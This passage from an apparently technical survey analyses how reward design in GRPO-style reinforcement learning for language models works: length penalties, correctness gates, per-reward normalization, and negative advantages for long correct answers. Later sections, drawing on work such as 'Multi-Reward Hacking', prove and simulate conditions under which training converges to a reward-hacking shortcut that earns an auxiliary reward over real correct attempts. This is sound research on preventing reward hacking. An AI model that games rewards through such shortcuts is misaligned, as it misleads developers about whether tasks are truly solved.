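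If the developer adds the format bonus instead, any group with both boxed and unboxed answers produces a signal, and 90% of groups have both. In a failed group with two boxed answers, those two get 1.73 and the other six get −0.58. The cancellation of λ helps here because even a small bonus teaches the format quickly, and the risk is small, as with R1-Zero's tags. This is a good reason to gate brevity and leave format ungated, as LC-R1 does.

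Relative to training on correctness alone, the gate loses nothing, since failed groups had no effect there either.

### Sums and products after normalization

The previous section gave Li, Lou and colleagues' formulas for how far an answer's total lies above or below the group mean. Two propositions turn these into advantages by dividing by the group's standard deviation. R is again the task reward and S the length score, which is higher for shorter answers, while σ is a standard deviation within the group. For the sum R + λS, Proposition 3.1 gives

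[(R − μ_R) + λ(S − μ_S)] / √(σ_R² + λ²σ_S² + 2λ·Cov(R, S)).

The numerator is the same deviation as before, with the fixed coefficient λ on length. The denominator is the standard deviation of the total reward. If better answers tend to be shorter, its covariance term is positive, which increases the standard deviation.

In the failed group, σ_R and the covariance are 0, so the denominator reduces to λσ_S. The λ then cancels, and the advantage becomes (S − μ_S)/σ_S.

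When R does vary and λ is small, the denominator is close to σ_R, so the length deviation has an effective weight of about λ/σ_R. If half the answers are right, σ_R is 0.5 and a λ of 0.1 has an effective weight of 0.2. If one in sixteen is right, σ_R is 0.24 and the same λ has an effective weight of 0.41. The division magnifies correctness by the same factor, so the two rewards keep the developer's chosen ratio within each group. Between groups the ratio is distorted, and a short answer to a problem the model can't solve can count as much as a right answer to another problem.

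Proposition 3.2 gives the advantage for the product R·S:

[R(S − μ_S) + μ_S(R − μ_R) − Cov(R, S)] / √Var(RS).

Here the coefficient on length is the answer's own task reward. The coefficient on the task deviation, R − μ_R, is the group's average length score, μ_S, which is the same for every answer. Subtracting the covariance makes the numerators average to zero. The denominator is the standard deviation of the products.

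The table gives a worked example for a group with one answer of each kind. Short answers have S = 0.8 and long ones have S = 0.6, so μ_S = 0.7 and the covariance is 0.

| Answer | R | S | R(S − μ_S) | μ_S(R − μ_R) | Advantage, product | Advantage, sum with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 1 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 1.26 | 1.18 |
| Right, long | 1 | 0.6 | −0.10 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
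| Wrong, short | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.98 | −0.78 |
| Wrong, long | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.98 | −1.18 |

Under the sum, a wrong answer does better by being short. Under the product it doesn't.

Li, Lou and colleagues conclude that with a product, length control is weak when rewards are low and gets stronger as the model improves. This holds when comparing answers within a group, and when every answer scores exactly 0. It fails when all the answers in a group get the same low partial credit. If all four answers above scored R = 0.1, the products would be 0.08, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.06. The short answers would get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, exactly as if all four had been perfect, because the division removes R just as it removes λ from a sum. On tasks with partial credit, a product can therefore put full pressure on length even when every answer in the group is poor.

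The written strength of a penalty may be a poor guide to its effect. Their chat experiments used α = 0.00133 instead of 0.33, so an answer of twice the average length lost only about 0.13% more of its reward than an average one. Even so, the trained Qwen3-8B averaged 1,178 tokens on one chat benchmark, against 2,343 with plain GRPO. This is probably because answers in the same group often had nearly equal quality scores, so a tiny difference in the penalty factor could decide which ones ranked higher.

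### Normalizing each reward separately

The GDPO paper (Liu et al., January 2026) raises another objection to summing the rewards. The total doesn't show which rewards an answer earned, and dividing by the standard deviation then hides some of the differences between totals.

Their example has two yes-or-no rewards and two answers, so each answer's total is 0, 1 or 2. Totals of (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all give advantages of (−0.71, 0.71), and every tie gives (0, 0). (The standard deviation here divides by G − 1; dividing by G would give −1 and +1.) So when the other answer earns nothing, an answer that earns both rewards gets the same advantage as one that earns a single reward.

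GDPO changes the order of operations:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by the weight of that reward.
3. Add up the results for each answer.
4. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole training batch, and divide by their standard deviation over the batch.

With equal weights, totals of (0, 1) still give (−0.71, 0.71) before the last step, but totals of (0, 2) now give (−1.41, 1.41) because the better answer scores higher on both rewards. The last step keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds more rewards. Without it, training occasionally failed to converge.

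In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to the continuous scores they use to train image-captioning models. They prove that if the other answers in a group stay fixed, an answer's GRPO advantage depends only on its total score, so a precise but incomplete caption can get the same advantage as a complete but careless one. This happens because the scores are summed, and it would happen even without normalization.

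Merging outcomes isn't always a fault. A correctness gate, for example, deliberately gives short and long wrong answers the same reward. *LightningRL* (2026), which trains models for both correctness and decoding speed, reports that normalizing the rewards separately substantially reduced the share of answer pairs with nearly identical advantages. But more distinct advantages help only if correct answers get the higher ones.

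GDPO does restore some of the weight's meaning. It applies the developer's weight after dividing within the group, so in the failed group of eight the brief answer gets 2.65λ, where GRPO gives it 2.65. The last step, dividing by the standard deviation over the batch, can undo some or all of this. Suppose λ = 0.1, every group has both brief and long answers, and the two rewards are uncorrelated. If every group also has right and wrong answers, the standard deviation is about 1 and the brief answer ends up with 0.26. If only one group in twenty does, the standard deviation falls to about 0.24 and the brief answer gets 1.08. If the batch has no right answers, λ cancels completely.

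The table shows the advantage each method gives to the one brief wrong answer in a group of eight, with λ = 0.1.

| Other seven answers | Sum, GRPO | Sum, mean subtracted only | GDPO, before the batch step | Gate, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 long wrong | 2.65 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 1 long right, 6 long wrong | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.11 | −0.38 |
| 4 long right, 3 long wrong | −0.84 | −0.41 | −0.74 | −1 |

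None of GDPO's four steps gives correctness priority. If the two rewards have equal weights and a group has one correct but long answer and one wrong but short answer, the normalized rewards cancel and both answers get an advantage of 0. The same happens in a group of three where two answers earn only one reward and the third earns only the other, because the two normalized rewards are exact opposites. Liu and colleagues write that this group would get nonzero advantages under GDPO, but that is wrong when the weights are equal. Li, Woo and colleagues prove that equally weighted normalized rewards cancel in groups of any size in which every answer earns exactly one of the two rewards.

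When the rewards don't cancel, separate normalization favors whichever success is rarer in the group. If the weights in the last row of the table were equal, the one brief answer would get 2.65 for brevity and −1 for being wrong, a total of 1.65. Each right answer would get 1 for being right and −0.38 for its length, a total of 0.62. GDPO would therefore favor the brief wrong answer over the right ones in this group, while GRPO on the plain sum would give all five of these answers 0.77.

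An earlier method, *MO-GRPO* (2025), also scales each reward by its variance. It aims to make all rewards contribute evenly without manual tuning of their scales. This is sensible if the rewards are equally important, but not if correctness is supposed to dominate, because each added reward dilutes the contribution of correctness.

In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) blames such dilution for a failure. He trained a search agent with rewards for answer accuracy, grounding in sources, cost, avoiding redundancy and taking suitable actions. He tried four versions of his own per-reward normalization, and none did as well as a single reward gated on correctness. This is weak evidence, since one version was unstable and another ran out of memory. His explanation is plausible for at least the accuracy and cost rewards. More searching tends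 to improve accuracy but also raises cost, so the two normalized rewards work against each other.

When one reward is much easier to earn than another, Liu and colleagues recommend giving the easier reward only if the harder one reaches a threshold, rather than relying on normalization to set priorities. With correctness as the harder reward, this is a correctness gate inside GDPO. In a failed group, both rewards are then 0 for every answer, and the sum in step 3 is also 0.

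## Theory: when a brevity bonus for correct answers penalizes longer correct answers

A correctness gate stops training from promoting short wrong answers, but it can also lead training to penalize long right ones. If all eight answers to a problem are right and one is brief, the other seven get a negative advantage, as the previous section showed. The same can happen in groups that contain wrong answers. When most of the answers are right and many of those are short, the group's mean reward is high, and a long right answer can score below the mean even though it scores above every wrong answer.

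### A right answer with a negative advantage

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DRPO*, illustrate this with six answers to one problem, three right and three wrong. With a correctness reward only, each right answer gets an advantage of 1 and each wrong one gets −1. They then apply Arora and Zanette's length penalty. The right answers are 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens long, and their rewards fall to 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20, while the wrong answers stay at 0. The group's mean is now 0.254 and its standard deviation is 0.299, so the advantage of the longest right answer is

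(0.202 − 0.254) / 0.299 = −0.17.

Training would therefore make this answer less likely, although it would have made it more likely without the penalty. (The wrong answers get −0.85, so training still pushes them down much harder.)

This example uses a penalty weight of 1, well above the weights of 0.05 to 0.4 that Li, Chen and colleagues used when they trained models with this reward. At a weight of 0.2, the longest correct answer would get a reward of 0.84 and an advantage of 0.86. Its advantage becomes negative only at weights above 0.91.

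On easier problems, a much smaller weight is enough to give a correct answer a negative advantage. An appendix works through a group of ten answers, eight of them correct, under six published length rewards. All six rewards give at least one correct answer a negative advantage. Arora and Zanette's reward, with a weight of 0.4, penalizes only the longest correct answer, with an advantage of −0.02. HAPO, which compares each answer with the shortest correct answer found so far for that problem, gives six of the eight correct answers a negative advantage.

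### The pass rate at which the sign changes

Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, derives a general condition. The report describes Metis-1.6, a pair of language models that Vollmer built alone, and the reward used to train one of them for shorter reasoning. Suppose a share p of a group's answers is right. Of the right answers, a share q is short and earns 1, and the rest are long and earn 1 − λ. Wrong answers earn 0. The group's mean reward is

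p × [q + (1 − q)(1 − λ)] = p × [1 − λ(1 − q)].

A long right answer has a negative advantage if its reward, 1 − λ, is below this mean, which happens when

p > (1 − λ) / (1 − λ(1 − q)).

Vollmer set λ to 0.5 and counted a right answer as short if it was no longer than the median right answer in its group, so q was about one half. The threshold is then two thirds, which a group of 16 passes with 11 right answers. With 11 right, six earn 1 and five earn 0.5, so the mean is 0.53, just above the 0.5 that a long right answer earns. With 10 right, the mean is 0.47, which is below 0.5.

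The gate C(1 + λA) gives a reward of 1 + λ for a short correct answer and 1 for a long one, and the same calculation yields p > 1/(1 + λq). Vollmer's rule corresponds to λ = 1 for this gate, because a long correct answer receives half the reward of a short one.

| Bonus λ in C(1 + λA) | A quarter of right answers short | Half short | Three quarters short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 95% | 93% |
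| 0.5 | 89% | 80% | 73% |
| 1 | 80% | 67% | 57% |

Each entry is the pass rate above which long correct answers get a negative advantage. With a bonus of 0.1 and half of the correct answers short, a group of 16 answers exceeds this threshold only if all 16 are correct.

The effect also depends on how the developer defines "short". With a fixed length limit, the threshold falls as more correct answers get under the limit, but the pressure to shorten them ends once they all do. If the limit is the group's median length, about half of the correct answers always count as long, however short they become, so the pressure doesn't end by itself.

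The penalty for a long correct answer is small at the threshold and grows as the problem gets easier. In Vollmer's setup, when 11 of the 16 answers in a group are correct, a long correct answer has an advantage of −0.03 before scaling, compared with −0.53 for a wrong answer. When all 16 are correct, a long answer's advantage is −0.25.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation doesn't help, since dividing by a positive number never changes a sign. Scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 lowers the mean, which raises the threshold from 67% to 86% when λ and q are both one half. But this helps only because it makes brevity matter less relative to correctness, and a smaller λ would do the same.

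### The Metis-1.6 training run

Vollmer used this reward on Logos, the larger of the two models (10.2 billion parameters). An earlier stage of reinforcement learning had already shortened its reasoning drastically and lowered its scores. Vollmer then trained it for 78 steps on mathematics and science problems. The table shows its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on the February 2026 HMMT, a high-school mathematics competition.

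| Version of Logos | GPQA Diamond | Median tokens on GPQA Diamond | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 52.0% | 13,857 | 39.4% |
| Start of the reasoning stage | 35.9% | 978 | 12.1% |
| Step 40 | 43.9% | 1,122 | 36.4% |
| Step 50 | 41.4% | 1,002 | 42.4% |
| Step 78 | 34.3% | 676 | 24.2% |

Vollmer blames the late decline on negative advantages. By step 78 the average pass rate had reached 56.7%, and the easier groups were above two thirds. The model was then getting negative advantages for correct solutions of roughly 1,200 to 3,000 tokens. Vollmer argues that short reasoning can't have been the problem in itself, since the model at step 40 reasoned briefly and scored well.

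This interpretation is plausible, but the run doesn't establish it. An average of 56.7% means only some groups had passed the threshold. The HMMT scores come from 33 problems with one attempt each, so the fall from 42.4% to 24.2% amounts to six problems. The GPQA decline is more reliable, at 19 of 198 questions between steps 40 and 78. But the median answer also became 40% shorter over those steps, so the model may have been reasoning too little, regardless of the signs of the advantages.

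Vollmer's remedy was to set any negative advantage of a correct answer to zero, but the affected run had already finished, and Vollmer never repeated it. Three other training runs on Logos used the remedy, for 2, 18 and 20 steps. They were too short to show whether it prevents the decline, because the original run was still improving at step 40. The 18-step run, on knowledge tasks, raised the HMMT score by 21 points, but the original run had gained 24 points in its first 40 steps without the remedy. The cause of the decline is therefore inferred from the algebra and the timing.

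### Is the negative advantage a fault?

There is a good argument that penalizing longer correct answers is not a defect. A developer who rewards brevity wants long correct answers to become less common. If a model always solves a problem, its short solutions can become more likely only if its long ones become less likely. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* compared a length reward applied only to correct answers with one applied to all answers, and the restricted version gave both shorter outputs and higher accuracy. The paper's explanation is that the restriction concentrates the pressure on shortening correct answers, which is the effect that Vollmer and Li, Chen and colleagues describe as a defect.

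The sign of an individual advantage also matters less than it seems. When advantages aren't divided by each group's standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, the average update follows the gradient of the expected reward, and subtracting the mean only reduces noise. If the mean weren't subtracted, every correct answer would have a positive signal, but the average update would favor short answers just as much. Vollmer's run is close to Dr. GRPO in this respect because it divided by a single scale for the whole batch.

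So it makes more sense to compare average rewards, as with careful work and guessing. Under Vollmer's reward, a short method earns a higher average reward than a long one if it is right more than half as often as the long one. If the long method is right 95% of the time and the short one 80%, training moves the model to the short method and lowers its accuracy by 15 percentage points. If both are right 95% of the time, the switch doesn't lower accuracy, and the negative advantages have the effect the developer wants.

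Pressure toward brevity does harm when shorter reasoning is less accurate and the bonus is large enough to outweigh the difference. It can also do harm when habits from easy problems carry over to hard ones. When only correct answers earn the bonus, most of the pressure comes from easy problems, because their groups contain many correct answers. A hard problem's group does nothing to counter that pressure if every answer in it is wrong. This may have happened to Logos in its earlier stage, where three quarters of the prompts were formatting and tool-calling tasks, which need little reasoning, and none were science questions. After 198 steps, its GPQA Diamond score had fallen from 52.0% to 43.4% and its score on AIME problems from 60% to 40%, while its reasoning had become five to six times shorter.

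Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, provide more direct evidence of harm from a gated bonus. They trained Qwen3-1.7B twice with a bonus of up to 0.3 for short right answers and no length term for wrong ones. The original model scored 88.8% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, using 5,553 tokens per answer. One of the two runs collapsed:

| Step | Accuracy, first run | Tokens, first run | Accuracy, second run | Tokens, second run |
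|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6% | 4,678 | 87.8% | 2,778 |
| 600 | 88.0% | 3,937 | 80.6% | 1,634 |
| 800 | 87.0% | 2,977 | 67.8% | 970 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% | 2,255 | 59.6% | 591 |

In both runs, halving the length lowered accuracy by only about a point, probably because the model was removing redundant checking. Further cuts lowered accuracy much more. Lee and colleagues classify the first run as stable, but its accuracy on OlympiadBench, a harder set of contest problems, fell from 55.3% to 33.2%, a loss that testing only on MATH-500 would mostly have missed.

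Their explanation for the collapse, that advantages grow without limit as correct answers become similar in length, can't be right because normalization fixes the advantages' overall size. But normalization also keeps the push toward brevity at full strength however small the remaining length differences are, which could have the same result. Their method weakens the bonus when recent accuracy drops. It kept MATH-500 accuracy at 88.4% with 62% fewer tokens, although accuracy on the hardest fifth of difficulty levels still fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

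### Comparing right answers only with each other

Li, Chen and colleagues propose DRPO, a method that prevents wrong answers from affecting how it compares long and short correct ones. It builds on DisCO, an objective that raises the scores of correct answers and lowers those of wrong ones. An answer's score, s, is its average log-probability per token.

To add brevity, they look for a distribution P over right answers that maximizes

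(expected length reward under P) − β × KL(P, the model's current distribution over right answers).

The length reward is 1 − length/C, where C is the maximum length. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, so β limits how far P can shift toward short answers. (The paper calls this parameter λ, but it works in the opposite direction from the λ used here, with smaller values giving more pressure toward brevity.) The best P has an exact formula, so there is no need to train a model to find it or to collect new answers. It amounts to giving each right answer the weight

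w = exp(length reward / β) / (average of exp(length reward / β) over the right answers).

Training then maximizes

(average of w × s over right answers) − τ × log(average of exp(s/τ) over wrong answers),

subject to a limit on how far the model moves in one update. The second term pushes down the wrong answers, most strongly those the model gives the highest scores, and τ controls how much it concentrates on them. The weights w are always positive and average 1. If β is infinite, they all equal 1 and the objective is DisCO again.

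With β = 0.1 and C = 8,000, the three correct answers in the six-answer example get weights of 1.85, 0.99 and 0.15. Training still reinforces the reasoning in the longest one, but only slightly.

An answer with a positive weight can still become less likely. If the model always gets a problem right, its correct answers can't all gain probability, and those with small weights will tend to lose it to those with large ones. DRPO removes the influence of the pass rate on the weights, but it still shifts probability from long correct answers to short ones.

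Li, Chen and colleagues trained three models with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They compared each method with the same method without a length reward. On the 7-billion-parameter model, DRPO cut the average length from 3,053 to 1,502 tokens, and the model lost 2.6% of its accuracy. With Arora and Zanette's reward, the average fell from 2,975 to 1,841 tokens, and the model lost 7.1% of its accuracy. In a separate test on logic puzzles, DRPO shortened answers by a third with no loss of accuracy.

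These strong results don't isolate the effect of the normalization, because DRPO also uses a different underlying objective from the methods it beats. The sign change also can't account for all of the other methods' losses. With Arora and Zanette's reward at a weight of 0.2 and groups of eight, as in these experiments, a right answer can fall below the group's mean reward only if all eight answers are right.

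DRPO doesn't prevent accuracy loss on hard problems. On grade-school problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model cut its answers from 1,563 to 356 tokens and lost only 1.1% of its accuracy. On AIME problems, its efficiency score at the strongest brevity setting was −0.73. This score is the fraction of length saved minus ten times the fraction of accuracy lost, so the model lost at least 7% of its accuracy in relative terms. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest using a larger β for harder problems, but leave this to future work.

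### Clamping the advantages

Vollmer's remedy takes one extra line of code, which replaces A with max(0, A) for every correct answer after the advantages are computed as usual. This leaves the positive advantages of short correct answers and the negative advantages of wrong answers unchanged.

*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger version a year earlier. Its method, DEPO, raises the advantage of every correct answer to at least the smallest positive advantage in its group and caps the advantage of wrong answers at zero. Without the cap, an ordinary wrong answer, which scores 0, could get a positive advantage, because DEPO scores overlong answers −1 and these can pull the group's mean below 0.

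The table shows the effect of these repairs on the six-answer example. The last column lists DRPO's weights. These aren't advantages, so only their relative sizes can be compared with the other columns.

| Answer | Correctness only | With length penalty | Clamp at zero | DEPO's clamp | DRPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 2,000 tokens | 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.85 |
| Right, 2,500 tokens | 1 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 0.99 |
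| Right, 4,000 tokens | 1 | −0.17 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.15 |
| Each wrong answer | −1 | −0.85 | −0.85 | −0.85 | separate term |

The drawback of DEPO's clamp is that the 4,000-token answer now gets the same advantage as the 2,500-token one, so training no longer reinforces the shorter answer more strongly.

The clamp at zero keeps that preference but removes only part of the pressure toward brevity. In a large group where every answer is right and half are short, Vollmer's reward gives the short answers +0.25 and the long ones −0.25 before scaling. The clamp raises the −0.25 to 0, but raising the probability of the short answers still takes probability from the long ones. On average only the gap between the two values matters, and the clamp reduces it from 0.5 to 0.25. Halving the pressure this way could help, but a smaller λ would achieve the same in these groups. In a group with 11 of 16 right,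 the clamp only changes −0.03 to 0.

Results from Tan and colleagues are consistent with this. Besides the length penalty, DEPO reduces the credit for text that comes after the model first reaches the right answer. Without this reduction but with the length penalty and the clamp, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.9% on four mathematics tests with 4,944 tokens per answer, compared with 71.3% and 7,263 tokens for plain GRPO. The clamped model was less accurate even though all its right answers had positive advantages.

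### Calibrating the penalty

GR3 keeps the ordinary advantages and limits the strength of the penalty instead. Li, Lou and colleagues don't try to protect every right answer. They ask only that a right answer of average length keep an advantage of at least zero. Under GR3's factor such an answer earns 1/(1 + α), so the condition is

1/(1 + α) ≥ the group's mean reward.

During a short calibration phase at the start of training, they measure how often this holds for different values of α, then choose the largest value for which it holds consistently, for example at least 99.9% of the time. For mathematics, this value was 0.33. With α = 1, answers became much shorter but training improved accuracy less. Values below 0.33 gave longer answers and no consistent gain in accuracy.

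Unusually long correct answers can still get a negative advantage. Suppose α is 0.33 and the other correct answers in the group are of average length. When half the group is correct, a correct answer gets a negative advantage if it is longer than about 5 times the average. This threshold falls to 2.3 times the average when three quarters of the group is correct, and to 1.3 times when 15 of 16 answers are correct.

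Li, Lou and colleagues argue that in groups like the last one, no penalty is small enough to keep every right answer's advantage positive. With rewards of 0 or 1, that is true only if all the answers are right. A single wrong answer in 16 lowers the mean by about 6%, and a weak enough penalty lowers the longest right answer's reward by less than that. With α = 0.05, the limit in a group with 15 right answers rises to 2.4 times the average length. A penalty that weak would do little to shorten answers, so the problem remains in practice.

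When every answer is correct, even the condition for an average-length answer fails. For example, with α = 0.33, two correct answers that are 0.5 and 1.5 times the average length earn 0.86 and 0.67. Their mean reward is 0.764, while an answer of average length would earn 0.752. GR3's factor falls more steeply at short lengths than at long ones, so the mean reward exceeds the reward for an average-length answer whenever the lengths differ.

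This is why GR3 drops such groups from training. *APR* (2026), a method for penalizing redundant reasoning, also trains only on groups that contain both right and wrong answers, so that length is never the only difference between the answers. Dropping all-right groups does not hurt correctness, but it means the model is no longer directly trained to be brief on the easiest problems, where there is probably the most to cut. GR3 still shortened answers substantially in its benchmarks, so the mixed groups seem to be enough to train the model to be brief.

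*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) instead applies a length reward only to problems whose pass rate is above a threshold, which always includes those with every answer correct. On these problems, the reward penalizes long correct answers relative to the average correct answer, within fixed upper and lower limits. After training, the model's answers were much shorter and its accuracy was close to the original. Negative advantages for long correct answers are evidently tolerable when the problems are easy enough to solve with less reasoning. The method applies no length pressure to hard problems, where the model needs that reasoning.

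## Theory: which behavior training converges to

Comparing average rewards shows which behavior earns the most, but not whether training converges to it. For example, a model that mostly makes real attempts might never sample enough shortcuts to learn them. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues prove which behavior training converges to in a simplified setting with two rewards. The simulated learner from the first section, which improved and then switched to a shortcut, is one case of this setting.

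### The two-reward model

The policy faces a single problem and chooses among three actions: giving up, taking a shortcut that always earns the auxiliary reward, or making a real attempt at a correct answer. Two numbers set the odds:

- Compatibility, η, is the chance that an answer earns both rewards. It is the same for the shortcut and the attempt.
- The primary success rate, ρ, is the chance that an attempt is correct when it doesn't earn both rewards.

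| Action | Both rewards | Correctness only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shortcut | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Attempt | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

The main example is the earlier simulation, which has η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, so an attempt is right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 91% of the time.

The policy has one adjustable number per action, called a logit, and raising an action's logit makes that action more likely. The analysis applies the average GRPO update at every step instead of sampling groups of answers.

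### Theorem 1: equal treatment leads to the shortcut

Theorem 1 covers rules for the total reward f(C, A) that treat the two rewards alike, so that f(1,0) = f(0,1). The total must also be higher for one success than for none, and at least as high for two as for one. The plain sum C + A meets these conditions. For any such rule, if η and ρ are both below 1, the probability of the shortcut tends to 1 from any starting policy, with any step size and any group size of two or more answers.

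The proof first compares average rewards. With probability η, both actions earn both rewards and there is no difference between them. Otherwise the shortcut gets f(0,1) for certain, while the attempt gets the equal amount f(1,0) with probability ρ and f(0,0) with probability 1 − ρ. The shortcut's average lead is therefore

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0)).

For the plain sum in the example, this is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. The shortcut does better only because attempts sometimes fail.

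GRPO trains on advantages, and its normalization preserves this order. If the other answers in a group stay fixed, raising one answer's reward never lowers its advantage. Under every policy, the shortcut therefore has a higher average advantage than the attempt, and giving up never does.

A common attempt can still gain faster than a rare shortcut, because an action's logit changes in proportion to its average advantage times its current probability. This happens, for example, when the policy gives up 80% of the time, attempts the problem 19% of the time and takes the shortcut 1% of the time. But giving up becomes less likely relative to the shortcut at every step and eventually disappears. The average advantage over all actions, weighted by their probabilities, is zero. Once only the shortcut and the attempt remain, the shortcut's advantage must therefore be positive and the attempt's negative,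 so training converges to the shortcut.

In the example, the learner starts by giving up 50% of the time, attempting 45% and taking the shortcut 5%. With groups of eight and a step size of 0.1, GRPO took 10,235 steps to reach 99% shortcuts. Li, Woo and colleagues scored the learner during training with an assumed true reward of 0.9C + 0.1A. The score rose at first, then fell toward the shortcut's value of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. A policy that always attempts scores 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.83.

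Convergence can be extremely slow. At ρ = 0.5 and η = 0.8, starting from the 80/19/1 split above, the simulation took a million steps to converge. If η or ρ equals 1, the two actions earn the same reward, and training converges to whichever was more likely at the start.

Part of Theorem 1 follows from *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), which proved that exact policy gradient converges to the action with the highest average reward from any starting point. After t steps, the remaining shortfall in reward is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best action has during training. If that probability drops to 1%, the bound is 10,000/t. Dr. GRPO's average update follows the same gradient, so comparing average rewards is enough to determine which behavior it converges to. Theorem 1 adds that dividing by the standard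 deviation doesn't stop training from eliminating the attempt.

The theorem depends heavily on giving both actions the same η, an assumption that R1-Zero's tags don't fit. If every answer has the tags, an attempt that is right 91% of the time averages a reward of 1.91 under the plain sum, and a guess that is right 10% of the time averages 1.10. Training on the sum then favors the attempt, even though the rule treats both rewards alike.

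### Theorem 2: a gate reverses the result

With the correctness gate, scaled so that the maximum reward is 1, the probability of the attempt tends to 1 if η < 1 and ρ > 0 (Theorem 2). This holds from any starting point and for any λ > 0.

The proof repeats the earlier steps with the two actions swapped. With probability η, both actions earn the full reward of 1. Otherwise the shortcut earns 0, while the attempt earns 1/(1 + λ) with probability ρ. The attempt therefore earns (1 − η)ρ/(1 + λ) more than the shortcut on average, which is 0.405 in the example if λ = 1. Its average advantage is now the highest under every policy, so training eliminates first giving up and then the shortcut. In the simulation this took only 395 steps, and the true reward ended near 0.83.

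The proof also works for λ = 0, which is training on correctness alone. So the theorem shows that the gated bonus does no harm in this model, but not that the gate improves accuracy. In the cases Li, Woo and colleagues computed with η above 0, a larger λ slowed convergence.

The claim that any positive λ works again depends on the shared η. In the earlier guessing examples, where the gate had thresholds of 5 and 0.5, exact policy gradient with λ above the threshold would converge to guessing despite the gate.

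The condition that ρ is above 0 matters in practice too. With ρ = 0.1 and η = 0.95, one simulation needed 1.2 million steps. If both are 0, the policy never changes. Verma's gate worked because his correctness score gave partial credit, which kept the gate open for a meaningful share of answers. For tasks where nearly every answer scores zero, he recommends starting with supervised training, partial credit or easier problems before adding the gate.

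### When the outcome counts as hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. It proves that, when all randomized policies are allowed, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank the policies identically or one of them is constant. Almost any imperfect reward is therefore hackable in this sense.

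The definition in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, introduced earlier, is narrower because it looks only at the policies that maximize the combined reward. Under Theorem 1, the only such policy is always to take the shortcut, so the question is whether the attempt has a higher true reward. If the true reward is correctness alone, the answer is yes whenever ρ is above 0. If it is a weighted sum with weight w_C on correctness and w_A on the auxiliary property, the attempt is better by

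(1 − η)(ρw_C − w_A),

so the outcome is hacking only if ρw_C > w_A.

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the comparison is 0.81 against 0.1, so taking the shortcut is clearly hacking. A developer who values both properties equally has no reason to object to the shortcut, because ρ is below 1. On a problem hard enough that ρ = 0.1, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09 against 0.1, so the shortcut is slightly better even for a developer who cares mostly about correctness.

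### Rules outside Theorem 1

The obvious way to avoid the result of Theorem 1 is to weight the two rewards unequally. Under C + λA, exact policy gradient and Dr. GRPO converge to the attempt if λ is below ρ and to the shortcut if it is above. For GRPO, Li, Woo and colleagues had to compute the limit numerically, with η = 0 and groups of eight. The table shows the value of λ below which the policy converges to the attempt.

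| ρ | Exact gradient or Dr. GRPO | GRPO, 85% attempts at the start | GRPO, 60% shortcuts at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

(A 0 means that the shortcut took over even at a weight of 0.001, the smallest they tried.)

Dividing by the standard deviation helps on easy problems, where one shortcut alongside seven correct attempts gets an advantage of −2.65 even if its reward is only slightly lower than theirs. It hurts on hard problems because the auxiliary reward's weight cancels when every attempt in a group fails. Li, Woo and colleagues conclude that no single weight is safe for a mixture of problems, but this is strictly true only if the policy learns each problem separately.

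The AND rule also treats the rewards alike, but it pays nothing for a single success, so Theorem 1 doesn't cover it. In this model, both actions earn the AND reward with probability η. They tie, and the one that is more likely at the start takes over. (In most of the paper's training runs with this rule, accuracy collapsed.)

Normalizing each reward separately, as MO-GRPO does, breaks a step of the proof because two answers with the same total can get different advantages. From the same starting policy, MO-GRPO still converged to the shortcut at η = 0.1, in 7,186 steps, but stayed with the attempt at η = 0.2. When ρ = 0.9, the outcome depends on the starting policy once η exceeds 0.18. Above that value, a learner that began with 50% attempts and 20% shortcuts still ended up taking the shortcut.

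### Penalties for leaving the starting model

The theorems leave out a penalty that many developers use, which is β times the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that GRPO with this penalty and a 0-or-1 reward converges to a success rate that depends on β and on the starting model's success rate. This final rate is higher than the starting model's but generally below 100%.

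The penalty can also change which action dominates. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use the standard formula for the best policy under it, in which each option's probability is proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(reward / β).

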